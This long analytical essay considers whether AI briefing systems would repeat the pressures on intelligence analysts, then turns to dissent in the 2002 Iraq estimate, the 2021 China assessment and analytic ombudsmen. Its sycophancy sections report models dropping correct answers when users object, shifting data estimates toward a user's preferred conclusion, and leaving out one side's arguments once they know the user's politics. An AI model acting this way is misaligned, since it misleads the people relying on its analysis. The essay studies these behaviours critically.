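For an AI briefer, the harder problem is knowing when to apply the method. A trainer can look up the answer to a trivia question, but not whether a government will close a strait next month. The trainer would have to use past questions whose outcomes are now known, and hope that the lesson carries over. The method also needs software that can detect when an answer endorses a view. Shapira and colleagues concede that this is difficult when the endorsement is implicit or lies in the selection of facts, and a briefing can easily mislead in either way.

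### What raters actually prefer

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta, examined three public collections of human choices between answers. The team used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claims. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries, they were 15.8% and 14.3%, and the remaining 70% of pairs were ties. The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

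Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story in which people teach models to flatter them. That seems fair, with two reservations. First, the averages hide some strong preferences for validation. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned towards the more validating answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Second, a weak preference can still have a large effect. If ties count as half a vote each, HH-RLHF's raters favoured the more validating answer about 55% of the time. At a β of 0.25, that could move a model from 30% agreement to 50%, while Community Alignment's 51% would move it only to about 33%. This calculation is crude because it doesn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved and ignores everything else that raters care about.

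The pressure can come from a second model as well as from human raters, since developers now often have a model score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against rubrics that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, and against paired rubrics that played the same values down. Training on the rubrics that stressed these values led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often. However, the researchers had deliberately searched for values likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

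### Following sycophancy through the stages of training

If training on approval were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when preference training begins. Researchers cannot check this for most released models, because developers publish only the final version. A few projects release a copy of the model from each stage of training, and two studies in 2026 used these copies to check for the increase.

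*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open models SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. It measured each one after pretraining (the "base" model), after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, after preference training, and at release. The first test, SycEval, counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user argues back. The opinion test, from earlier work by Perez and colleagues, counts how often a model sides with a view the user has expressed, so a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%. ELEPHANT measures social flattery in personal advice, such as reassuring someone who has behaved badly.

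| Test and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
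| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every row, the fine-tuned model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. The largest late increase, almost 12 points on OLMo 3's opinion score, came from a final stage that uses programs to check answers and doesn't involve anyone's approval.

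Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. To check it, they added the pattern artificially, which made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but barely changed OLMo 3. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples activated the pattern about equally, but training included between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This suggests that fine-tuning is the bigger source, although the measure shows only a correlation. Within the preference data, the answers raters chose activated the pattern more than those they rejected, so preference training did push toward agreement, as expected.

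Many of the study's fine-tuning examples came from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. This leaves a gap that is hard to close, because a small model that copies those examples may be picking up behavior that the commercial models learned from other people's approval.

The second study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), separates two behaviours that are often both called "sycophancy". The researchers tested 13 copies of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They sometimes put a wrong claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes let the model answer first and then objected.

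They also separated how hard a suggestion pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measured firmness by the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested answer. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the lead. If a suggestion shrinks the lead by 2 units, a model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model with a lead of 4 does not. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so finished models can look more independent than their base versions while giving a user's suggestion just as much weight.

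Every base model deferred to claims made in the question. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and training mostly preserved such rankings. Across ten chosen comparisons, the base and released versions pointed the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this effect is hardly deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

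In conversation, by contrast, the three base models that could follow the exchange mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models gave way even more often when the user named a wrong alternative. Those trained past the base stage followed it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before their first answer. How firmly they had held the answer made little difference for most of these models, though the released version of Qwen2.5 did resist when it was sure. The effect of preference training varied. It reduced the problem in Tülu 3, where the fine-tuned copy gave way most, but in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage of training.

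The two studies largely agree. Both find that sycophancy appears well before preference training, and that preference training sometimes increases it and sometimes reduces it. Base models gave way often in Yang and colleagues' first test but seldom under Yao and colleagues' bare objection. The difference is probably mostly due to the rebuttals in the first test, which escalate to reasons and citations and may well move a model that a plain "are you sure" does not. Confirming this would require running both tests on the same models. Yao and colleagues also cite contrary work by Blank and colleagues, which places most of the growth in capitulation at the preference stage.

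The stage studies do not refute Shapira and colleagues either. The tilt formula describes how a probability changes from its starting value but does not explain where that value came from. If the reward favours agreement on only a minority of requests, preference training should raise some scores and lower others, which is what the table shows. The main tests in these studies used models with at most 8 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have, so preference training could have a much larger effect in those systems.

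### Tasks closer to an analyst's work

Officials are more likely to let analysts know which conclusion would be useful than to tell them to agree with a false statement, which they rarely do. Allen and Peterson tested the first kind of pressure on AI models, using their invented hospital data. In the neutral version, they asked each model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other versions, they wrote "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", or that they do not, and asked the model to show it with the same data. They collected 2,160 responses, half of them on a copy of the data relabelled as shop revenues.

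The true average effect at the end of the period was a rise of 4.17%. Because the effect built up slowly, a sound but simpler analysis of the whole period would find about 2%. The stronger models generally reported larger effects when the user wanted a rise and smaller ones when the user wanted none. The shift toward smaller effects was especially large in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate models under neutral wording. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable than older ones.

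Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skill may produce both results. A model that knows many defensible ways to analyse data has more ways to reach a desired answer, and one that reads requests well is better at noticing which answer is desired. Part of the trade-off may instead come from how they measure stability, which is by the drop in a model's estimate as a share of its neutral estimate. A weak model that found no effect under either wording would count as perfectly stable. A separate score for method and accuracy does not have this flaw. It also fell most for the best models, but they had started with the highest scores.

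The wording was also more direct than a hint. A model told to "show" something might reasonably think it was being asked to argue one side. Allen and Peterson reply that an honest assistant could present the case charitably without changing its estimate. They are right, and intelligence readers need assistants to meet that standard. Their experiment does not identify which stage of training caused the shifts, because the companies have not released intermediate copies of these models.

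A reader can influence a model without expressing a wish. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short, balanced news items on 450 American policy disputes and asked for a comment. One version of the prompt described the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", another gave only the user's opinion, and a third gave both. Three models, two of which were among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

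A description of the user was enough on its own to move all 13 models towards the politics they associated with it, in some cases by 7 points or more. The models that responded most to a description tended to respond least to a stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi-K2.5 shifted widely with the user's identity but leaned slightly away from opinions the user expressed, so it would have passed a test that used only stated opinions.

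Users' stated opinions distorted the content of the comments more than their identities did. The share of comments that left out one side's facts or arguments was 9% with no information about the user, 20% with an identity and 28% with an opinion. This may be the study's most worrying result for an AI briefer, since a reader cannot see what a briefing omits. Giving five of the models a political persona changed their positions but hardly changed how far a user could shift them, so an instruction to play a centrist would probably be a poor defence.

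These figures need some caution because the scoring models agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.63 on a sample of 100 comments) and another model wrote the disputes and the news items. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar using a different method. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A briefing system that stores its readers' interests and past questions would supply such a profile every day.

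### Does the model have one answer and give another?

An analyst censors herself only if she still holds the judgment she leaves out. To investigate whether a model similarly still represents an answer it leaves out, researchers can look at how its answer develops as it processes text through a stack of layers. A technique called the logit lens estimates, at each layer, which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

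Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions with a user's wrong opinion added. The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Three of the seven (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) were base models, which again suggests that this kind of deference does not require training on approval.

They then looked inside two of the models. Without the opinion, Llama 3.1 developed a preference for the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion, it never developed a strong one, and began to favor the user's choice at around layer 19. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like a failure to reach the truth than a case of reaching it and then overriding it. If so, the model would have no candid judgment for a safeguard to bring out.

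This evidence has limits. The logit lens finds information only in the form that the model's final layer would turn into an answer, so the correct answer could survive elsewhere in the network. The test also covered only one-letter replies, but many current systems write out long reasoning first and might reach the right answer there before giving a different one.

A model that gives way in conversation is more like an analyst backing down in a meeting. It has already given the right answer, often with near certainty, and drops it after an objection that contains no evidence. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because an honest revision should depend on how strong the original grounds were. But they measured only the probabilities of the final answers, so it remains unknown whether the first answer persists inside the model after the objection.

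### What is left of the comparison with career fear

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object to the word "sycophancy" because it implies insincerity in pursuit of personal advantage, and the tests detect neither. The researchers would prefer a term such as "agreeableness bias" unless studies also examine how people perceive the behaviour. The objection applies even more strongly to "self-censorship", since a shift in a model's hospital estimate shows only that its answer depends on what the user wants.

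Prendergast's subordinate is the closer match to a model, because his report depends on his pay and not on fear. But he decides what to report each time, and would report honestly tomorrow if his boss began to pay for accuracy. A model's tendency to agree comes from training that has already finished. A promise of protection from reprisal, or a reader's sincere wish to hear bad news, could affect the model's report only by appearing in the text it is given. Changing the tendency itself requires retraining the model.

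The studies of training stages weaken the comparison further. If a model learns to defer largely from ordinary text and example answers, it is more like a recruit who picked up the house style from old files than an official who saw colleagues lose their jobs. Changing who gives approval would then correct only part of the problem. The developer would also have to examine the examples, including any past intelligence papers among them.

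Whoever runs a model can ask it the same question twice, once with the reader's opinions and profile and once without them, and anyone can compare the answers. An analyst's manager cannot do this with an analyst who already knows what the president wants, because the analyst cannot forget it.

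## Do recorded dissents reach the people who decide?

When the agencies that prepare an estimate disagree, a dissenting agency can print its objection alongside the majority's judgment. The other agencies then cannot remove the objection to produce a common text, and officials who read the estimate can see that the experts are divided. The benefit depends largely on whether people include the dissent when they later copy from the estimate.

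### How a disagreement gets into an estimate

Most dissents arise during coordination. If an agency objects to a sentence, the drafters can soften it until everyone accepts it, or keep it and let the agency state its own view. Softening is easier, but it hides the disagreement, which some respondents to ODNI's survey also complained about.

A dissent carries the name of an agency or a senior official, not of the analyst who first had the doubt. This gives her some protection, but she has to persuade her own organisation before she can object to anyone else's judgment. Her superiors may also keep track of such objections, as Central Command's did. If she disagrees with her own chief, the estimate generally won't include her dissent.

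During the Cold War, dissenters mostly used footnotes, and officials still speak of an agency "taking a footnote". A footnote points to the exact sentence in dispute but leaves little room for reasons. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons put dissents in a parenthesis, a bullet point, text boxes and an annex. In 2021, the NIC gave a disagreement about China one sentence in the summary and two paragraphs in the body, under the heading "Minority View".

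Outsiders cannot reliably count dissents over the years, because many estimates remain partly or wholly secret. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that requests government records, asked for the Iraq estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text. The released parts contain dissents from three organisations on four subjects.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), the ODNI directive also known as ICD 203, does not require footnoted dissents or set up a dissent channel, though some accounts credit it with such protections. Curlee, for instance, lists both among the protections the directive enhances. One of its nine tradecraft standards is that significant differences in judgment should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read the analysis. Drafters could arguably comply with a sentence noting that analysts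 disagree, without saying who disagrees or why. Agencies were also already printing dissents in 2002, five years before the first version of the directive.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The NIC issued the estimate in the month Congress voted to authorise a war. Most agencies judged that Iraq was restarting (“reconstituting”) its nuclear weapons program. Their main evidence was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

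The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was restarting the program but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) doubted both claims. It wrote that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have one. On the tubes, INR accepted the Energy Department's technical judgment and added that Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested them in ways that did not fit centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases. INR thought it far more likely that Iraq wanted the tubes for artillery rockets.

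The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) contains the excerpts that the White House released in July 2003, which show where each dissent appeared.

| Disputed judgment | Who dissented | Where the dissent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq is restarting its nuclear program | INR | Text box closing the Key Judgments, with a pointer in their opening paragraph |
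| The tubes are for centrifuges | Energy Department | One-sentence parenthesis in the Key Judgments |
| The tubes are for centrifuges | INR | The same closing text box, and an annex |
| Iraq is seeking uranium in Africa | INR | Annex on page 84; the claim itself is on page 24 |
| Iraq is building drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents | Air Force intelligence | Bullet point in the Key Judgments |

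The Senate Intelligence Committee noted in its 2004 investigation that only INR disagreed that Iraq had begun restarting its nuclear program. A reader who counted dissenting agencies would have underestimated the doubt on the most important nuclear question, because the Energy Department accepted the conclusion despite having rejected a large part of the evidence for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 95% chance that Iraq has restarted its program if the tubes are for centrifuges, and a 40% chance if they are not. If he is 90% sure that they are for centrifuges, his overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 90%. If the Energy Department persuades him that there is only a 20% chance that they are for centrifuges, his estimate falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 51%. The parenthesis about tubes should then have lowered his estimate that Iraq had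 restarted the program, even though the department that wrote it sided with the majority on that question.

The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate to the public that same October. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), it did not mention the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force or INR. Where agencies had disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts believe", so readers could not tell whether the doubters were a few individuals or the department with the relevant technical experts. The drafters also made some of the majority's judgments sound more certain. For example, they cut "we assess" from the claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, which presented a judgment as fact.

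Officials with clearances could read the classified text. In a statement to The New York Times for *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004), George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration on the tubes. His statement does not establish who read them, and there is no reliable count of the legislators who opened the full estimate. Anyone who finished the Key Judgments would have seen INR's main objections. But an official who read on page 24 that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to buy uranium ore would not have learned until sixty pages later that INR found the African reports "highly dubious". In January 2003, President Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

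Later papers had also left out the dissents. In December 2002, US analysts assessed Iraq's declaration to the United Nations about its weapons and faulted Iraq for not explaining the tubes or its efforts to obtain uranium from Niger. The papers' titles described them as "U.S. analysis", but the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure* found that they omitted the known dissents of INR and the Energy Department. The committee also received information that one of the papers, dated December 17, went to the president before either organisation could comment. A president who read only that paper would not have learned of the dispute, which the agencies had put in writing eleven weeks earlier.

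After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear program and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The agencies had judged that Iraq possessed both chemical and biological weapons, and the released excerpts contain no dissent from that judgment. The Air Force disputed only what the drones were for. Recorded dissent offers no protection when every agency makes the same mistake, and readers may take the absence of a dissent as a sign that the judgment is reliable.

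### One officer's view of China

The National Intelligence Council sent its classified assessment of foreign threats to the 2020 election to President Trump, senior officials and congressional leaders on January 7, 2021. In the declassified version, *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), the majority judged with high confidence that China had considered trying to change the outcome but had not done so. No agency backed the minority view, which came from the National Intelligence Officer for Cyber, the council's senior specialist in the field, even though the council had prepared the assessment under his auspices.

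He had moderate confidence that China had taken at least some steps to hurt Trump's chances, mainly through social media and official statements. He gave more weight than his colleagues did to signs that Beijing wanted Trump to lose and had increased its efforts over the summer. He agreed with them that China's main aim was to counter policies hostile to it, and that no information suggested it had tried to interfere with voting or counting.

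Part of the dispute was about definitions. The assessment defined "election influence" to include efforts meant to affect, directly or indirectly, candidates or voters' preferences, and the officer argued that some of China's activity met that definition. The majority's main judgment concerned efforts "intended to change the outcome", a narrower test. Because the minority view includes the officer's reasoning, a careful reader can see that the two sides were much closer than the words "did" and "did not" suggest.

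This assessment recorded dissent better than the Iraq estimate did. The public version kept the dissent in both the summary and the body, and the council stated that its judgments were identical to the classified ones. But the assessment reached the president two months after the election. The Washington Examiner's *Jan. 6 committee misled about China and Iran influence efforts in 2020* names the officer as Christopher Porter. He had written dissenting memos before the vote. Mint's *Who is Christopher Porter?*, drawing on The New York Times, describes one from October 2020 in which he expressed only low-to-medium confidence.

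Porter also had the support of John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, who wrote on January 7 of "undue pressure being brought to bear on analysts" with an alternative view (The Washington Times, 2021). The intelligence community's ombudsman investigated the underlying complaints separately. Porter stayed in his post until the summer of 2022, though he says that under President Biden his superiors took him off election work after he raised concerns with lawmakers. Nobody has independently verified this claim.

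The dissent became a political issue again in July 2026, when Trump gave a televised address and released hundreds of pages of records on the 2020 election. The White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2026) accuses officials of deliberately suppressing intelligence about foreign interference, but does not mention that the council had printed the minority view five years earlier. *Fact-checking Trump's address on China, the 2020 election and what documents show* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026) called the accusation misleading for this reason.

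That is a good answer to the claim that officials hid the disagreement from the public, but it doesn't show what the president had learned before the vote. The White House quotes an analyst who admitted "deliberately massaging" the President's Daily Brief to keep election intelligence out of it. Just Security's *An Initial Readout of Trump's Election-Interference Speech*, however, cites a July 2020 paper on Chinese cyber activity against election-related targets that the CIA had distributed widely to cleared readers. The released files also include a December 2021 email in which Porter complained that colleagues had described similar Chinese activity inconsistently. Just Security reads the email as evidence of a real analytic dispute but not, by itself, of suppression. Much of the material remains redacted, so we can't yet rule out that someone withheld information.

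Trump's opponents simplified the record as well. Senator Mark Warner said that the agencies "unanimously agreed that China did not even try to change a single vote", according to KSL's *Trump accuses China of 2020 voting interference, contradicting US intelligence findings*. This fits the assessment if he meant tampering with votes, which Porter did not allege either. But a listener could easily conclude that nobody had dissented about China.

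### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Diplomats can send a disagreement directly to the top of their department. The State Department recognised a right to dissent in February 1971, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history by the diplomats' professional association, AFSA. At first there were no rules about who could dissent or to whom. In 1970, fifty junior officers had signed a letter to the secretary of state opposing the invasion of Cambodia. A newspaper report in November 1971 suggested that the department wanted to curb leaks to the press.

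A later version of the rules, printed in The Foreign Service Journal (2016), opens the channel to all US citizen employees, at home and abroad, who have dissenting or alternative views on substantive policy. Complaints about management or personnel generally do not qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the State Department's Policy Planning Staff passes each message to the secretary, the deputy secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff has two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply.

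The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) prescribes discipline for anyone who retaliates against a user of the dissent channel or reveals a message's author or contents to unauthorised people. This secrecy protects dissenters, but because the department does not publish the messages, outsiders cannot judge how well the channel works.

The channel's early record was poor. Nobody used it in 1971 and only four officers did in 1972, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which funds journalists. One of them, Jack Perry, protested against the bombing of North Vietnam that Christmas and had no effect on policy. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the office for Cyprus, sent a dissent against Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's policy there. He lost that job within days and waited five months for a reply, which only acknowledged receipt. His career recovered after Kissinger left,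 but by then colleagues had seen that an officer could lose his job after dissenting.

Written protection did not remove this fear. In The Foreign Service Journal (2015), a new officer in Mexico describes asking past winners of an award for dissent how to use the channel. One said he had spent weeks imagining how his message could ruin his career before he sent it, and told her that in her place he probably wouldn't do it. These accounts come from people who did eventually speak, and a count of messages would miss the officers who gave up.

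Confidential dissents with many signatories have also leaked to newspapers, as happened with one on Syria in 2016 and one on the ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries in 2017. A leak can give a dissent far more readers, but it also gives senior officials a reason to treat the channel as a form of public protest.

Policy dissent differs from the dissents in an estimate because it concerns what the government ought to do. Investigators could eventually check whether INR was right about the tubes, but no inspection could establish that the United States should have followed a different policy in Cyprus, since the answer also depends on what one values. The two kinds of dissent can overlap. In July 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul used the Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left, which was both a forecast and an argument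 for acting sooner. The channel would therefore be a poor model for intelligence dissents if copied whole, but its deadline for a reply is worth borrowing, because readers of an estimate have no duty to answer the agency that disagreed.

### When a dissent makes a difference

Institutional backing gets a dissent into print but may do little beyond that. INR's doubts had the bureau's full backing and a box in the most widely read part of the estimate, yet they were left out of the public version and the December papers. Porter had no agency behind him, but he held a senior post on the council and the director agreed with him, which may have helped his dissent more than another agency's signature would have.

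When a dissent gives its reasons, an official can use it without having to trust the dissenter. An official who read INR's box could have asked the majority why a country with a secret bomb program would shop for parts so openly. The Energy Department's parenthesis gave only its conclusion, so an official could see why it mattered only if he already knew that the department employed the experts on centrifuges.

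The placement of a dissent matters in every later document too. Senior officials are more likely to see a judgment again in a daily brief or a draft speech than to reread the estimate, so someone has to copy the dissent each time. Curlee proposes that Congress require intelligence chiefs to preserve dissents when they recall or substantially revise a paper. This would help, but her rule, as described, would not cover a new paper that repeats the majority's old judgment, which is roughly what happened in December 2002.

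An official who has already decided can ignore even a prominent and well-argued dissent. The dissent may still be useful to others. In 2004, the Senate committee could reconstruct who had doubted what because the agencies had written it down. Analysts, however, may want more than to be proved right two years later. Some analysts in ODNI's survey had stayed silent because they expected nothing to change, and a printed dissent that nobody answers could easily confirm that belief.

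### What a model's dissent would need

An AI briefer has no bureau to speak for it, and nobody is required to include it in coordination. Porter's minority view is the nearest precedent, but his senior post and professional reputation gave it weight. Officials would need some other reason to consider a model's dissent.

A model's dissent would first have to be its own answer, as far as that idea applies to a model. Models often shift towards an opinion they have just read, so an agency should collect the model's judgment before showing it the coordinated draft or any information about the reader. Staff could save that answer with the probability the model gave, then show it the draft and record any difference that remains. If the model changes its answer, the record should show which new evidence it cited. Asking a model to write a dissent from a finished paper would be closer to assigning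 someone to disagree.

The text could follow the minority view of 2021 quite closely, giving a confidence level, the points of agreement and the evidence that the model weighs differently. It should also cite the reports it relies on, because a model can produce a fluent explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. An analyst can check whether those reports support the claim, even if she cannot check how the model arrived at it.

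A record of past performance could partly replace institutional backing. Suppose 10 of every 100 judgments are wrong, and a model disputes 8 of those but also 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of its 26 dissents, or 31%, are justified, and a busy official will soon learn to skip them. If it disputes only 5 of the sound ones, 8 of its 13 dissents, or 62%, are justified. An agency could measure the share of justified dissents on past questions with known answers, and print the figure for similar questions beside each new dissent. For rare events, such as a first nuclear test, there would be too few past cases for a reliable estimate.

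Agreement among several copies of the same model would be weak support for a dissent. If twenty runs produce it, the answer is stable, but the copies share their training and can share a mistake, as several agencies did when they relied on the same tubes.

Software could solve the problem of December 2002 more easily than people did. An agency could use it to attach a dissent to the judgment it disputes, so that the dissent appears whenever a later brief or summary repeats the claim. A named officer should have to accept or reject the dissent in writing by a deadline, as the State Department's planners must answer a diplomat who dissents. Without such an officer, a model's objection could go unread even if everyone has access to it.

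Porter's dissent was used politically, and the risk of such use is greater with models. An official who dislikes a judgment cannot easily produce a national intelligence officer who disagrees with it, but he can ask a model again. If a model dissents by chance in one run out of ten, an official who runs it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one dissent to quote. Agencies would therefore need to keep every run and its full prompt, including those in which the model agreed with the majority, and to print the number of runs.

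## Can an ombudsman protect an analyst who fears for a career?

An analyst whose chief blocks her dissent can take the matter to an ombudsman. He can advise her in confidence, raise the problem with people far above her and sometimes investigate. But he cannot make a manager restore a deleted sentence, and he cannot reinstate her if she loses her job.

### From a director's initiative to a legal duty

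The CIA has had an ombudsman for politicization since the early 1990s, when Robert Gates ran the agency. Several analysts had accused him at his 1991 confirmation hearings of slanting work on the Soviet Union, which he denied. The post rested on the director's authority, so a later director could presumably have abolished it.

The 2004 intelligence reform law, which created the Director of National Intelligence, also created a second ombudsman. The law provides for someone to counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into politicization or poor tradecraft. A Senate aide who helped draft the law, quoted in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), linked the office to the suspicion that agencies had bent their judgments on Iraq's weapons to suit a policy.

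Congress wrote the CIA's own ombudsman's office into law on December 27, 2020. The U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* gives it more definite duties than ODNI's office has. The CIA ombudsman must investigate complaints about analysis, survey the workforce every year and monitor subjects where he sees a heightened risk of bias. He sends Congress's intelligence committees annual reports on the survey and the complaints, and quarterly reports on the subjects he is monitoring. He must pass complaints about intelligence collection to the official who supervises it.

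| | CIA ombudsman | ODNI ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute of 2020 | Law of 2004 and ICD 203 |
| Who may hold the post | Current or former senior CIA staff officer, chosen by the CIA director | Senior executive with no other position at ODNI |
| Response to a complaint | Must take reasonable steps to investigate, decide whether bias occurred and recommend a remedy | May counsel, arbitrate, recommend or open an inquiry |
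| Confidentiality | Not mentioned in the statute | Promised, with exceptions |
| Power to order a correction | None | None |

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency writes that a set of sanctions is failing. Her branch chief moves the finding to the last page and tells her the front office has had enough bad news. She thinks he has broken the analytic standards.

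ICD 203 requires every agency head to designate a person or office to answer such concerns, and she must first go to the one in her own agency. If the designated official persuades the branch chief to restore the finding, the matter ends without anyone outside the agency hearing of it.

An analyst can go to ODNI's ombudsman once she has exhausted her own agency's procedure, or earlier if she believes that procedure will not keep her complaint confidential. ODNI requires only that she believe this, so she does not have to prove that anyone would leak her name. But the exception covers only confidentiality, so an analyst who trusts her agency's official to be discreet but expects him to do nothing must still exhaust the agency's procedure first.

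The ODNI ombudsman then treats her complaint the same way as one from ODNI's own staff. He might explain that the edit was fair, speak to her managers or open an inquiry. If he concludes that the branch chief was wrong, he can recommend a change, but the agency decides whether to make it.

The ombudsman must handle all this confidentially so that analysts can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct, violations of law or ethics, or cases where the law otherwise rules it out. The exception for violations of law could matter a great deal, because the 2004 law itself requires objective analysis and a grave case of politicization may therefore violate it. The directive does not explain how the ombudsman should treat such a case. An analyst with a serious complaint would be wise to ask whether it will stay confidential before she describes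 it.

Confidentiality also has a practical limit. If only three people cover the sanctions and one of them has been arguing with the branch chief for a week, the chief will probably guess who complained. If he then gives her a poor assignment, the ombudsman has no power under ICD 203 to reverse it, and could not restore a security clearance either. A separate statute lets an officer appeal a clearance decision to a panel, but Curlee points out that the agency head can ignore the panel's findings.

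### How many analysts know where to go

In ODNI's 2022 survey, 63% of respondents across the intelligence community said they knew the role of their own agency's ombudsman, and 88% of those said they knew how to contact that ombudsman. For the community's ombudsman, the figures were 59% and 78%. Multiplying each pair shows that about 55% of respondents knew both the role of their own agency's ombudsman and how to make contact, and about 46% knew both for the community's.

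These figures may make the offices look better than they are, because people interested in analytic objectivity were probably more likely to answer. People can also know where to complain but not feel safe doing it, like the Treasury staff who avoided the ombudsman for fear of retribution.

ODNI also asked respondents for the main way each agency could better promote analysis that met the standards. Only 7% chose more publicity for the ombudsman, while 23% chose more training, 20% chose more open and consistent review of drafts, and 16% chose a commitment from leaders to protect objective analysis. Respondents could pick only one answer, so the rest may still have thought the ombudsman useful, but the results suggest that many of them wanted to change the reviewing that gives rise to complaints.

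### What Barry Zulauf found in 2020

In October 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked Barry Zulauf, then the intelligence community's ombudsman, to look into possible politicization of intelligence on threats to that year's election. Ombudsmen at three agencies had already brought him complaints, and he had begun a review. He interviewed analysts, managers and senior leaders, collected emails, and granted anonymity to people who made it a condition of sharing documents or comments. His report, ODNI (2021), went to the committee on January 6, 2021.

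Zulauf found "politicization from above and below". Much of what he described from above concerned delays and edits. The acting director, Richard Grenell, delayed a May 2020 NIC memo for weeks, and Zulauf thought some of the editing appeared politically motivated. An earlier revision had moved the discussion of gaps in the intelligence to the front, which analysts felt buried the threat. The official who wrote that opening defended it as good tradecraft, and it might have been, since a reader should know what the agencies don't know.

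Zulauf considered a set of talking points from March 2020 the worst case. Most of the people who drafted them were not analysts, and the points did not fully reflect the agencies' agreed view. Experienced officers were reluctant to deliver them. Zulauf could not find anyone who admitted writing them.

John Ratcliffe, Grenell's successor, insisted on adding material about China to an August assessment although he knew that analysts disagreed. He told Zulauf that the intelligence supported him. Zulauf accepted that a director may reach his own analytic conclusion, as long as the intelligence supports it and he does not publicly present it as the agencies' joint view.

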